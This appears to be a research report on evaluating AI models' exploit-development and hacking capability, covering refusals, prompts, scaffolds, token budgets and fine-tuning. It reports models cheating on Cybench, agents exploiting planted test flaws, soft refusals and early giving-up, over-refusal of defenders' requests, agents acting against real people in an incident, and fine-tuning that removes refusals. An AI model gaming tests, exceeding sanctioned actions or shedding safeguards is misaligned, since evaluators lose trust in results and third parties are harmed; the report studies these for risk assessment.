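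A refused request can still give the user something useful. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra often worked for a long time before the filter stopped them, and in 12 cases they had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in their workspace. GPT-6 Astra's filter stopped almost every refused request immediately.

Some refusals are also hard to spot. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes "soft refusals" on Cybench by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model gave general advice on solving the puzzle but took none of the steps. An automatic grader records this as a failed attempt, and only someone who reads the transcript will see that the model didn't try.

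### Does it help to say that the work is authorised?

Testers often tell a model that it is taking part in approved security research, but the effect is hard to predict. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four fairly small models carried out 400 simulated break-ins after being told the work was authorised, and none of them kept refusing. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 21.8 per cent of defenders' requests that mentioned authorisation, but only 13.7 per cent of the same requests without the mention. Some models may treat a claim of permission as a sign that someone is trying to trick them.

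The same short explanation of who is asking and why can lower one model's test score and raise another's. Saebo and colleagues tried four such explanations on 50 of their tasks. The explanations had little effect on three of the five models. Opus 5.5 complied with fewer of the safe requests, between 37 and 51 per cent depending on the explanation, down from 53 per cent. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky requests, between 21 and 51 per cent, down from 55 per cent.

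Mouzouni (2026), in *Mapping the Exploitation Surface*, ran about 10,000 trials in which coding agents could exploit flaws planted in their test environment. Every prompt told the agent to respect all rules, and the prompts differed in only one other sentence. Most kinds of sentence had no detectable effect, but sentences that changed what the agent took its goal to be led Claude Sonnet 4 to exploit the flaws in up to 40 per cent of trials. The planted flaws were the same in every condition, so these sentences changed the agent's willingness to exploit them.

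Refusals can depend on factors unrelated to the request. According to R&D World, the security chief of the internet company Cloudflare said that Mythos Preview refused to write a proof of concept against a live system, then agreed after an unrelated change to its working environment. When refusals change this easily, running each task once is a poor way to measure them.

### Giving up early

Claude Opus 4.7 exploited seven flaws in ExploitGym, while the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Wang and colleagues read the transcripts and found that Opus 4.7 had often classified the flaw as not exploitable and stopped. Its runs lasted an average of 14 minutes out of the two hours allowed, compared with 67 minutes for Opus 4.6.

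This looks like a lack of persistence, but the two models ran at different reasoning-effort settings. Wang and colleagues used the highest setting for Opus 4.6 and one step lower for Opus 4.7, because they had seen Opus 4.7 stop early so often. The counts of seven and 15 are also small and come from one attempt at each task.

Other evidence makes a real loss of skill less likely. Cheng and colleagues tested several Claude models on flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Opus 4.7 was the only model besides Mythos Preview to exploit one of the harder contracts. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports that the security company XBOW saw Opus 4.7's advantage in offensive work only after rewriting its prompts for the model.

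Giving up saves money, and it is sometimes the right decision because some of the flaws can't be exploited. Based on the average costs that Wang and colleagues give, Opus 4.7 cost about $440 per successful exploit over the whole test, and Opus 4.6 cost about $1,300. An attacker with many possible targets and a limited budget might well prefer Opus 4.7, despite its lower score.

Testers can push a model to continue, as ExploitBench does with its coaching messages. They can also state in the prompt that an exploit exists, though a real attacker may not know this. Instructions can make a model perform below its ability, so a low score is good evidence of inability only if the testers know exactly what the model was told.

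### The extra file for Mythos Preview

Two accounts of ExploitGym differ on how the models were prompted. Cheng and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, say that all models ran with identical prompts. Wang and colleagues say that every agent received the same user prompt except Mythos Preview, whose prompting was adjusted through an additional file called CLAUDE.md. Files with this name hold standing instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, so they work much like a system prompt. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials, and two of its researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, co-wrote both accounts.

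The two statements may be compatible if Anthropic's refers only to the text of the task and not to the extra file. The ExploitGym paper is more specific, though, so it is safer to assume that Mythos Preview had instructions the other models lacked. A page of advice is unlikely to explain its tenfold lead over Opus 4.6. The file could have contributed to its much smaller lead over GPT-5.5, but only a run of Mythos Preview without the file would show whether it did.

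The comparison would not have been entirely fair with identical prompts either, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tailoring the instructions to each model might raise the scores.

### Better instructions or more work?

Controlled comparisons of system prompts on cyber tasks are rare. Nobody appears to have published one for exploit development on the scale of ExploitGym, so the closest evidence comes from related tasks.

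Galea Curmi and Wilde asked four models to find security flaws in a large program used in real products. One prompt only told the model to look for vulnerabilities in a file. The other gave it a role, a table of flaw types, and advice on avoiding false alarms. The results table shows the average number of confirmed flaws over two runs and the cost per run.

| Model | Flaws, simple prompt | Flaws, detailed prompt | Cost per run, simple | Cost per run, detailed |
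|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | $99.70 | $108.20 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | $6.40 | $19.90 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | $13.30 | $70.80 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | $0.12 | $0.22 |

The detailed prompt more than doubled the number of flaws GLM-5.1 found but raised GPT-5.5's total by only 8 per cent. GPT-5.5 found well over twice as many flaws as GLM-5.1 with the simple prompt, but only about a fifth more with the detailed one. The measured gap between the two models therefore depends heavily on which prompt a test uses.

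GLM-5.1's runs became more than five times as expensive, so much of its gain probably came from working for much longer instead of stopping after a quick look. Its share of false reports also rose from 13 to 28 per cent. GPT-5.5's runs cost little more than before and produced fewer false reports, so its gain looks more like better work. Two runs are not many, however, and Galea Curmi and Wilde warn that a model's count with the simple prompt can shift by a third from one run to the next. Finding flaws is also a different job from exploiting them. A list of types of flaw helps with a search, but it is less clear how it would help a model exploit a flaw that has already been found.

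A prompt can also make a model flag more cases without making it better at telling real ones from false ones. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), a security-focused system prompt raised the share of real cases that two Gemini models caught in a detection task by 32 and 37 percentage points. A model can catch more real cases just by flagging more cases overall. Exploit tests are better protected against this problem, because a false claim to have broken in doesn't produce the secret string.

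### Telling a model not to cheat

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of system prompts on offensive tasks. The researchers gave 22 models the same 23 Cybench puzzles under three system prompts, with internet access. One prompt had no rule about cheating, another had a short instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately, and the strictest listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. A pass counted as clean if the transcript contained no attempt to cheat.

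| | No rule | Short rule | Strict warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Clean passes | 132 | 174 | 174 |

The middle column leaves out Grok 4.20, which ended most of its runs without doing anything. Leaving it out hardly affects the comparison, since it had only two clean passes without a rule.

The short rule barely changed the number of passes but raised the number of clean passes by about a third. Without the rule, many models had tried to look up answers to puzzles they could evidently solve themselves. Part of the rise comes from labelling, because a pass did not count as clean if the model searched for the answer, even if it found nothing useful and then solved the puzzle itself.

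The rule also changed which model looked best. Without it, GPT-5.5 had 15 clean passes and Claude Opus 4.8 had eight. With the short rule, Opus 4.8 led 20 to 17, and with the strict warning, GPT-5.5 led again, 16 to 14. Each model tried each puzzle only once per prompt, so some of this may be chance. A test that used only one of the three prompts would not have shown that the ranking could change.

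Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, found an even larger effect in ordinary programming. Three open-weight models had to repair or extend real software from two collections of tasks. The researchers added an instruction at the end of the task prompt to write a solution independently and not to fetch, search for or recall an existing one. Attempts at shortcuts fell by 45 to 81 percentage points.

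On SWE-bench Multilingual, one of the collections, the instruction lowered the share of tasks solved in a single attempt by 7 to 13 points when the models had internet access, but changed it by about two points at most when they didn't. The instruction therefore removed successes that depended on copying, while the models remained about as good at the work itself.

Some of this should carry over to exploit tasks. A clear rule is easy to add and reduces visible lookups, including on Cybench's hacking puzzles. But those puzzles were mostly about cryptography, and none involved the memory errors that ExploitGym and ExploitBench are built on. ExploitGym already blocks most of the internet, so a rule against searching would have less to prevent there. A rule to use only the flaw in the task might have more effect, since GPT-5.5 captured 90 secrets through other flaws, but how much more is unknown.

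An instruction is much weaker evidence that a model isn't using remembered answers. When Ludwig and colleagues cut off the internet, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next visibly tried to rebuild the known solution from memory in 57 per cent of its runs. The instruction reduced this to 12 per cent. But the AI judges could recognise recall only if the model mentioned it in its reasoning, so part of the drop may have come from the model recalling the solution without saying so.

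Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes tried to get round the explicit limits set for each task. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a result.

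A ban on shortcuts also makes a test less like a real attack, just as blocking the internet does.

### Filters on or off?

The right test conditions depend on whose chances the testers want to estimate. To learn what an ordinary customer can get from a product, they should leave the filters and standard system prompt in place and count refusals as failures. They should also try several wordings and repeat the runs, because refusals vary so much. By this measure, GPT-5.5 gave an ordinary customer no help with ExploitGym's tasks.

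Testers have to remove a model's filters and tune its instructions on unscored practice tasks to learn the most it can do. Companies need to know this maximum because a filter may fail, a thief may steal the weights, or an approved researcher may abuse their access. AISI also tests this way. Its *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled.

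These conditions create their own risks, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. AISI's report describes another incident in July 2026, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

For open-weight models, the two conditions are almost the same, because anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can avoid a company's filter. Saebo and colleagues tested three open-weight models. One of them, MiMo V2.6 Pro, had ten refusals, all from the hosting company's filter.

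The baseline for uplift also depends on open-weight models. If a filter blocks an attacker from using the best closed model, the attacker can use an open-weight one instead. Removing the filter then adds only the difference in capability between the two models.

Neither condition describes a determined attacker who keeps trying to get past a product's filter. With GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, that attacker would have between zero and 120 successes. The number depends mostly on how well the filter withstands repeated attempts, which exploit-development tests don't measure.

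## How much do scaffolds, time and compute change the result?

Even when no filter blocks a model and it doesn't refuse the task, its score depends on its scaffold (the program around it) and on how long the testers let it run. These effects are hard to study separately because much of a scaffold's value lies in letting the model make good use of a long run.

### What a scaffold adds

The simplest scaffold only passes commands and results back and forth. Better scaffolds add specialised tools, such as a debugger that shows what is in memory. They also manage the model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. A long exploit attempt fills the context with source code and debugger output, so many scaffolds replace the older text with a summary. This step, called compaction, can lose a detail the model needs later. A scaffold may also divide the work among several copies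 of the model.

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why the company moved from an ordinary coding agent to an elaborate scaffold when searching its own software for flaws. Cloudflare estimates that one session with an ordinary agent usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line program before the context fills up. The scaffold has eight stages. In the main one, about fifty agents work at once, each looking for one type of attack in one part of the code. Agents in other stages try to disprove the findings, merge duplicates, and check whether an outsider's input could reach the flaw.

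Exploits have an advantage over bug reports here, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, a working exploit costs on average

c / p

A model that succeeds once in twenty attempts at $10 each produces an exploit for about $200, and nobody has to read the nineteen failures. False bug reports, by contrast, take up somebody's time, which is why Cloudflare needs agents to review them. An attacker can also ignore failed attempts while building an exploit on their own copy of the software, but on the victim's machine, a failed attempt may crash the program and alert the defenders.

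### Coaching and Codex on ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley ran nine models on their 41 V8 flaws, first on their own and then with coaching. They also ran GPT-5.5 inside Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. Each set-up had the usual three runs of 300 turns per flaw.

The coaching consists of three automatic messages. After fifty turns without a submission, the model gets a request to submit whatever it has. Once it has used three quarters of its turns, it gets a request to concentrate on the highest capability it can still reach. If it stops early, it gets a request to continue.

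The table shows the number of flaws on which each set-up reached each level in at least one run. The levels come from ExploitBench's ladder, where tier 3 covers primitives inside V8's heap sandbox and tier 2 covers primitives that reach beyond it.

| Set-up | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Ran own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, bare | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
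| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, bare | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coached | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | $20 |
| Mythos Preview, bare | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, coached | 38 | 37 | 27 | 16 | $299 |

With coaching, GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 on 22 flaws instead of 13, but coaching did not take it to a higher tier. Some of this gain may come from better reporting. The first message is meant to get models credit for partial results, and GPT-5.5 may already have built some of these primitives without submitting them, in which case the higher count doesn't represent extra help to an attacker.

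Gemini 3.1 Pro's results halved with coaching. Lee and Brumley attribute this to the coaching, but they also report that the coached runs lost their connection to Google's service about three times as often, which ended each affected run early. Coached Gemini ran the patched code on only 29 flaws, down from 40, although this is the easiest step and mostly requires reading the patch. The lost connections could explain much of that drop.

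The fall in Mythos Preview's code executions from 18 to 16 is small enough to be chance. A model with a one-in-three chance of exploiting a flaw in a single run will fail in all three runs about 30 per cent of the time. If the combined total of 21 flaws quoted in news reports covers the same runs, Mythos Preview exploited 13 flaws in both conditions, five only without coaching and three only with it, which also suggests chance. Coaching raised the cost per exploited flaw from about $1,400 to $2,300, including the cost of unsuccessful runs.

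For the other six models, coaching changed the result by at most five flaws at any tier. It might have mattered more if the bare condition had included less guidance. The standard prompt already includes instructions for every model not to give up and to keep working towards higher capabilities, so coaching mostly repeats this advice at a better moment.

GPT-5.5 succeeded only once in Codex, on a flaw where the bare model had already earned every flag except the last. Codex therefore helped it finish an exploit that it had nearly completed on its own. Mythos Preview exploited the same flaw in all three of its bare runs.

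The saving in cost is more striking, because a GPT-5.5 run in Codex costs about a fifth as much as a bare run. Codex manages the model's context, which the bare set-up doesn't do, and lets the model stop when it chooses. Lee and Brumley compared three runs of each, so someone with a fixed budget would get more out of Codex than the table shows. All 123 Codex runs together cost roughly $1,200 and produced one exploit, which is close to Mythos Preview's $1,400 per flaw. One success is far too little to establish a price, but two models can be far apart in score and still cost an attacker similar amounts per exploit, at least on the easier flaws.

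### Does the choice of model matter more?

Lee and Brumley conclude that the model matters more than the scaffold. Moving GPT-5.5 into Codex added one exploited flaw, while replacing GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview added 18. The comparison is lopsided, however, because it sets the strongest model they could get against a coding program that OpenAI designed for everyday software work. They tried Codex with only one model, and they did not run Mythos Preview in Claude Code or any model in a scaffold built for exploit development. Their result shows how much Codex helps GPT-5.5, but not how much scaffolds can help in general.

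ExploitGym provides a second comparison, because Wang and colleagues ran several models in the same agent program. In Claude Code, the worst model, GLM-5.1, exploited four flaws and the best, Mythos Preview, exploited 157, almost forty times as many. That difference is far larger than the effect of any scaffold change on ExploitBench. In Codex, GPT-5.5 exploited more than twice as many flaws as GPT-5.4. The Claude Code comparison isn't perfect, since Mythos Preview had its extra file of instructions and GLM-5.1 was working in a program designed for another company's models.

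The gap on V8 also remained when GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview each ran in its own maker's agent program. With the heap sandbox on, GPT-5.5 exploited three of ExploitGym's V8 flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 17. The lack of an agent program therefore can't be the main reason for GPT-5.5's poor result in the bare condition of ExploitBench. But Wang and colleagues didn't run any model in two different programs, so they couldn't measure how much either program contributed.

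Cloudflare also ran other leading models in the scaffold it used for Mythos Preview. These models found many of the same flaws and sometimes reasoned about them better than Cloudflare had expected. But they tended to stop after describing a flaw well, without combining the primitives into a working exploit. Similarly, on ExploitBench, several public models built primitives inside the heap sandbox but rarely escaped it. However, Cloudflare gives no counts, and it had used Mythos Preview to adapt the scaffold to that model's strengths, which may have put the others at a disadvantage.

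On present evidence, a good scaffold can make up for much of a model's weakness in finding flaws, but much less of its weakness in exploiting them in well-defended software. A scaffold designed by exploit specialists could change this. Wang and colleagues gave their models no tools made specifically for exploitation and say such tools might raise the scores.

Combining models is another way to improve a system without improving any one of them. Between them, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited 186 of ExploitGym's flaws, 29 more than Mythos Preview alone. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use different strategies. That may be right, but each model had only one attempt per task, so a second attempt by Mythos Preview might have added as many.

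### More time

The two-hour limit in ExploitGym cut off 36 per cent of GPT-5.5's runs and 24 per cent of Mythos Preview's. To test the effect of this limit, Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours per task. Opus 4.6 produced about 15 exploits in the first thirty minutes and very few after that. Mythos Preview was still producing exploits well after two hours, with no clear sign of levelling off.

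Judging by the overlaps between the models, the two-hour runs together exploited 190 different flaws. Adding the six-hour runs brought the total to 239. Opus 4.6 never exploited many more than 15, so Mythos Preview must have exploited most of the 49 new ones. If the long runs started afresh, some of the new exploits may be due to the extra attempt rather than the extra time.

These results make it hard to say how large the gap between two models is, because the measured gap grows with the length of the test. After half an hour, Opus 4.6 had achieved nearly all of its eventual successes, while Mythos Preview had achieved less than half of its own.

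A time limit also affects models unequally because some services respond faster than others. For this reason, Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of hours, and they cite an eightfold spread in the number of turns that models took in ExploitGym. However, much of that spread arose because Opus 4.7, at the low end, often gave up early and averaged only 54 calls per task. The fastest model made only about two and a half times as many calls per minute as the slowest. GPT-5.5 made 5.4 calls per minute and Mythos Preview 2.8, so GPT-5.5 could take almost twice as many steps in the same two hours. That makes Mythos Preview's lead more impressive as a measure of skill, but the number of steps doesn't matter to an attacker who needs an exploit within hours.

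ExploitBench's limit of 300 turns may have been too low for the strongest model, Mythos Preview. In runs where it escaped the heap sandbox, it needed 206 turns on average, with a standard deviation of 67, so some slower attempts probably ran out of turns. Lee and Brumley argue that reasoning, not the turn limit, held back the public models, because failed runs did not cluster at the limit. Their argument is persuasive for models that stopped early, although a better scaffold might have kept them going.

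Lee and Brumley also say that each step up the ladder takes about ten times as many turns as the one before. Their figures for Mythos Preview's successful runs show a smaller increase. It usually had its first primitives by turn 40, could read and write inside the sandbox by turn 60, and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200. With increases of this size, doubling the turn limit could produce a fair number of additional exploits, whereas it would hardly help if each step really took ten times as many turns.

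### More tokens

Testers often measure a budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests that the institute ran with the security company Irregular on models released up to November 2025. The newer models made good use of budgets ten to fifty times larger than usual, while older models gained less from the extra tokens. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

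AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or between five and six points per doubling. Gaining another 25 points at the same rate would take 25 times as many tokens again, or 1.25 billion. The formula can only hold over a limited range, because a success rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

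With the limit at 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A criminal group could easily afford that. The cost is a bigger burden for testers, who have to pay for many tasks and many repeats. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This falls at first as the limit rises, because very short runs almost never succeed. It rises again once most of the extra money goes to runs that already have no realistic chance of succeeding. For an attacker who wants many exploits, the most economical limit is near where cost per success is lowest, but one who needs a particular exploit may be willing to go far beyond it.

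Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates a larger effect from extra tokens. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Lyptus estimates that time horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, using five times as many tokens increased the time horizon by as much as about ten months of progress in the models themselves. The best open-weight model in the study, GLM-5, was only 5.7 months behind the leading models.

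The extra tokens may have had less effect than the results suggest. According to an anonymous summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed with 10 million tokens, so the model kept its earlier successes and got a second chance at every failure. If attempts are independent, a second chance with the same budget would raise its success rate from 50 to 75 per cent on tasks it solves half the time. The longest task in the summary's list takes an expert 6.8 hours, so if the list is complete, the 10.5-hour estimate comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the longest task tested.

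Lyptus's tasks also differ from exploit development. They come from seven test collections, listed in *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), that range from short command-line exercises to competition puzzles and CyberGym, whose tasks end at a crash. A larger budget may help more or less with a complete browser exploit than with these tasks.

AISI deliberately limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it compares time horizons across generations. With more tokens, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Even at 2.5 million, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. A fixed budget is sensible for tracking progress but poorly suited to finding the most a model can do. In AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks, models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

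In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) expects that the number of tokens a group can process, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit its attacks. In his experiments, agents built over 40 exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six, and Opus 4.5 solved four.

His argument works best for a group with many possible targets. With twice the tokens, it can try twice as many flaws and should get about twice as many exploits. If it uses them all on one difficult flaw, AISI's formula predicts a gain of only a few percentage points. A large supply of tokens is also little use with the wrong model. Opus 4.6, for example, ran for five and a half unproductive hours on ExploitGym.

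### Is the whole system the unit of risk?

The consulting firm Booz Allen argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing models by themselves seriously understates the danger. The firm had 18 models try to break into a realistic company network with no scaffold beyond a machine that ran their commands. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13. The firm then gave "Claude Sonnet" an attack harness, a scaffold with hacking tools and memory, and reports that it "rivaled" Mythos.

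The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* takes this to mean that the harness closed a gap of 67 points. The harness can't have done that by improving progress through the network alone. The index averages two scores, one for that progress and one for finding flaws in compiled software. Sonnet 5 scored zero on the second, so even a perfect network score would have raised its average only to 50. Booz Allen gave no score for the combined system, but its claim most likely refers to the network test.

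That test has little to do with developing exploits. An intruder in a company network has to carry out a long series of steps, keep track of stolen passwords and recover from mistakes, and memory and ready-made tools should help a great deal with this. The harness may also have made the model more willing to attack, since Booz Allen found that a model could refuse an attack in one set-up and carry it out in another. The harness was also compared with an unusually bare set-up, which left more room for improvement than a comparison with Codex or Claude Code would have.

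A later ranking confirms that a model can lead in network intrusion without leading in exploit development. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 took first place in Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), gaining full control of the network in every attempt. In Anthropic's own tests, however, the same model was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. A harness that greatly improves network intrusion may therefore do much less for exploit development.

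Booz Allen has a commercial interest too. According to The Next Web, it released the index alongside a product for stopping autonomous attacks. The result may still be right, but a claim that cheap software can make a weak model dangerous needs a published score and a description of the software.

Its general point is still sound, because attackers use whole systems. But the index continues to test models without scaffolds, even in the October update, which covers 30 models. Booz Allen admits that it doesn't know how far Chinese and open-weight models would get with good harnesses. Attackers can run those models without a company's filters, so testing them with good harnesses would be the most valuable measurement.

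Anthropic expects the scaffold to become the main sign of a high-risk attacker, as requests for hacking help become too common to tell attackers apart. How much a scaffold adds to uplift depends on who can get one. A novice can install some agent programs, as Sperisen and colleagues point out about Claude Code. A system like Cloudflare's requires engineers who know how to hunt for flaws. But Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to help build and improve its system, so the model may soon provide part of that expertise.

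## How much does fine-tuning add?

Testers and attackers can also fine-tune a model to refuse less or to hack better. Either kind of fine-tuning can raise a test score, but an attacker whose model already cooperates benefits only from better hacking.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall it after release. A closed model's developer keeps the weights and decides whether anyone else may fine-tune it.

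Removing refusals is the easier job. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before the company released the weights. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model scored about as well as before on a test of scientific knowledge. Attackers often don't need to do this training themselves, because people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

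How much fine-tuning changes a test score depends on how often the model refused before. On one biology test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, but after further training it scored higher than the human experts. On OpenAI's cyber tests, gpt-oss had never refused, so training it not to refuse brought no meaningful gain. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* described soft refusals by the same model on Cybench. Those refusals either lowered its score only slightly or persisted after this training.

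Adding skill takes more work, because it requires tasks, a way to check the answers, and enough computing power. The results of two 2025 studies seem to conflict on how much skill fine-tuning adds.

### A gain of 40 per cent for $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with very little money. The attacker has Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and eight GPU-hours (eight hours on one high-end AI chip), which cost less than $36. The attacker's only help comes from the model itself and an automatic check on whether an attempt has worked.

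The test consisted of 36 puzzles from InterCode CTF, a collection from a hacking competition for high-school students. Another 54 puzzles were used for practice. The unmodified model solved an average of 58 per cent of the test puzzles in a single attempt of up to 20 steps. Wei and colleagues report that using eight GPU-hours of compute can improve this result by more than 40 per cent.

They compared five ways of using the budget. The attacker can repeat the attempt until one succeeds, or allow more steps in each attempt. In prompt refinement, the model reads the transcript of its last failure and writes a short note on what to stop doing and what to try next, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt. In workflow refinement, the model rewrites part of its own scaffold and tests each version on the practice puzzles.

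Self-training is the only one of the five methods that changes the model's weights. Wei and colleagues ran the model once on the practice puzzles, kept the 33 transcripts in which it found the answer, and fine-tuned it on those.

The table shows the average number of test puzzles that remained unsolved after each change.

| Change | Attempts per puzzle | Unsolved, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16.2 |
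| Self-training, 5 passes over the transcripts | 1 | 16.8 |
| Self-training, 10 passes | 1 | 16.6 |
| 30 steps instead of 20 | 1 | 15.1 |
| Workflow refinement, two rounds | 1 | 13.2 |
| Plain repetition | 10 | 7.0 |
| Prompt refinement | 10 | 6.7 |

The 40 per cent gain must be relative. A gain of 40 percentage points would have taken the model from 58 to 98 per cent, leaving fewer than one puzzle unsolved. With prompt refinement and ten attempts, it solved 81 per cent, 23 percentage points above the baseline and 1.4 times as many puzzles.

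This comparison is also between a score from many attempts and a score from one. Allowing ten attempts, with the model and prompt unchanged, raises the score from 58 to just under 81 per cent, so repeated attempts account for nearly all of the headline gain. Retrying helps an attacker who can test exploits on a private copy of the target, but a gain from retrying isn't evidence that fine-tuning works.

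### Why prompt refinement came first

Wei and colleagues attribute the success of prompt refinement to a more efficient search, since each attempt builds on earlier failures instead of starting afresh. The method also needs no practice puzzles, and the model has to write only one extra piece of text for each new attempt.

Refinement did only slightly better than plain repetition. Its lead was largest after five attempts, when it left 8.0 puzzles unsolved and repetition left 8.9. After ten attempts, the lead was a third of a puzzle. Failures caused by badly formatted output fell from 2.9 puzzles to 0.2 with refinement, and Wei and colleagues credit refinement for this. But they also fell from 2.4 to 0.1 with plain repetition, so the notes can't have been the main reason. The same budget covers 33 plain attempts or 15 refined ones, and the extra plain attempts could be enough to reverse refinement's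 lead.

The evidence on self-training is mixed. Wei and colleagues report that the model trained for five passes beat the original at every number of attempts, but their counts in the table show that the original left slightly fewer puzzles unsolved. More training also made the model's attempts less varied. After ten passes, it got stuck repeating the same step on 1.8 puzzles, up from 0.9, and such repetition reduces the benefit of extra attempts.

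The fixed budget puts self-training at a disadvantage, because collecting the transcripts, training and testing took 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours and left little for further attempts. An attacker with hundreds of targets would train once and use the result on all of them. Training also matters more when an attacker gets only one chance, for instance against a live system that locks accounts after a few failures, because repetition and prompt refinement don't help there. Of the remaining methods, workflow refinement, which doesn't change the model's weights, did best in these results.

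### OpenAI's much larger attempt

Wallace and colleagues assumed a far richer attacker, who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles of high-school, college and unclassified difficulty, using the reinforcement-learning software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They gave the model a command line and a web browser but blocked sites that held solutions. They kept puzzles from professional competitions out of the training and used them as the final test.

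On those puzzles, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3, an OpenAI model already on sale. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, four of them easy, in which the model had to chain several steps into a complete intrusion. Every model scored zero on these unless it received hints.

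Wallace and colleagues then tried three further methods. They trained gpt-oss on successful transcripts from a stronger model, an internal forerunner of o3; had gpt-oss propose several next steps at every turn and choose the best; and allowed it more attempts. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. They estimate from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. They consider that many attempts feasible for a well-funded group working in a sandbox, but a deterrent for an intruder trying to stay hidden on a live system.

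Wallace and colleagues compare this result with biology, where the same approach had worked much better. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from using the browser, neither of which helped with hacking puzzles. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 per cent. Most failures had little to do with security knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or dropped a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on 264 more puzzles changed little.

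They also acknowledge that they may not have reached the maximum. The training set was small, with many cryptography puzzles and no real-world zero-days, and the scaffold was basic. The result is therefore much better evidence about training on puzzles than about training on real exploits.

Uplift depends on what attackers can already use as well as on whether training helped. A fine-tuned gpt-oss would have given an attacker little that o3 didn't already offer, since o3 scored at least as well and refused only 0.7 per cent of these tasks. Open weights still have advantages, because nobody can cut off the attacker's access.

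### What METR checked

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before OpenAI released gpt-oss. It met the researchers and read transcripts from the tests, a description of the training data, and an early draft with results for another model, o4-mini. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 working days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, although it removed one reference to a confidential draft.

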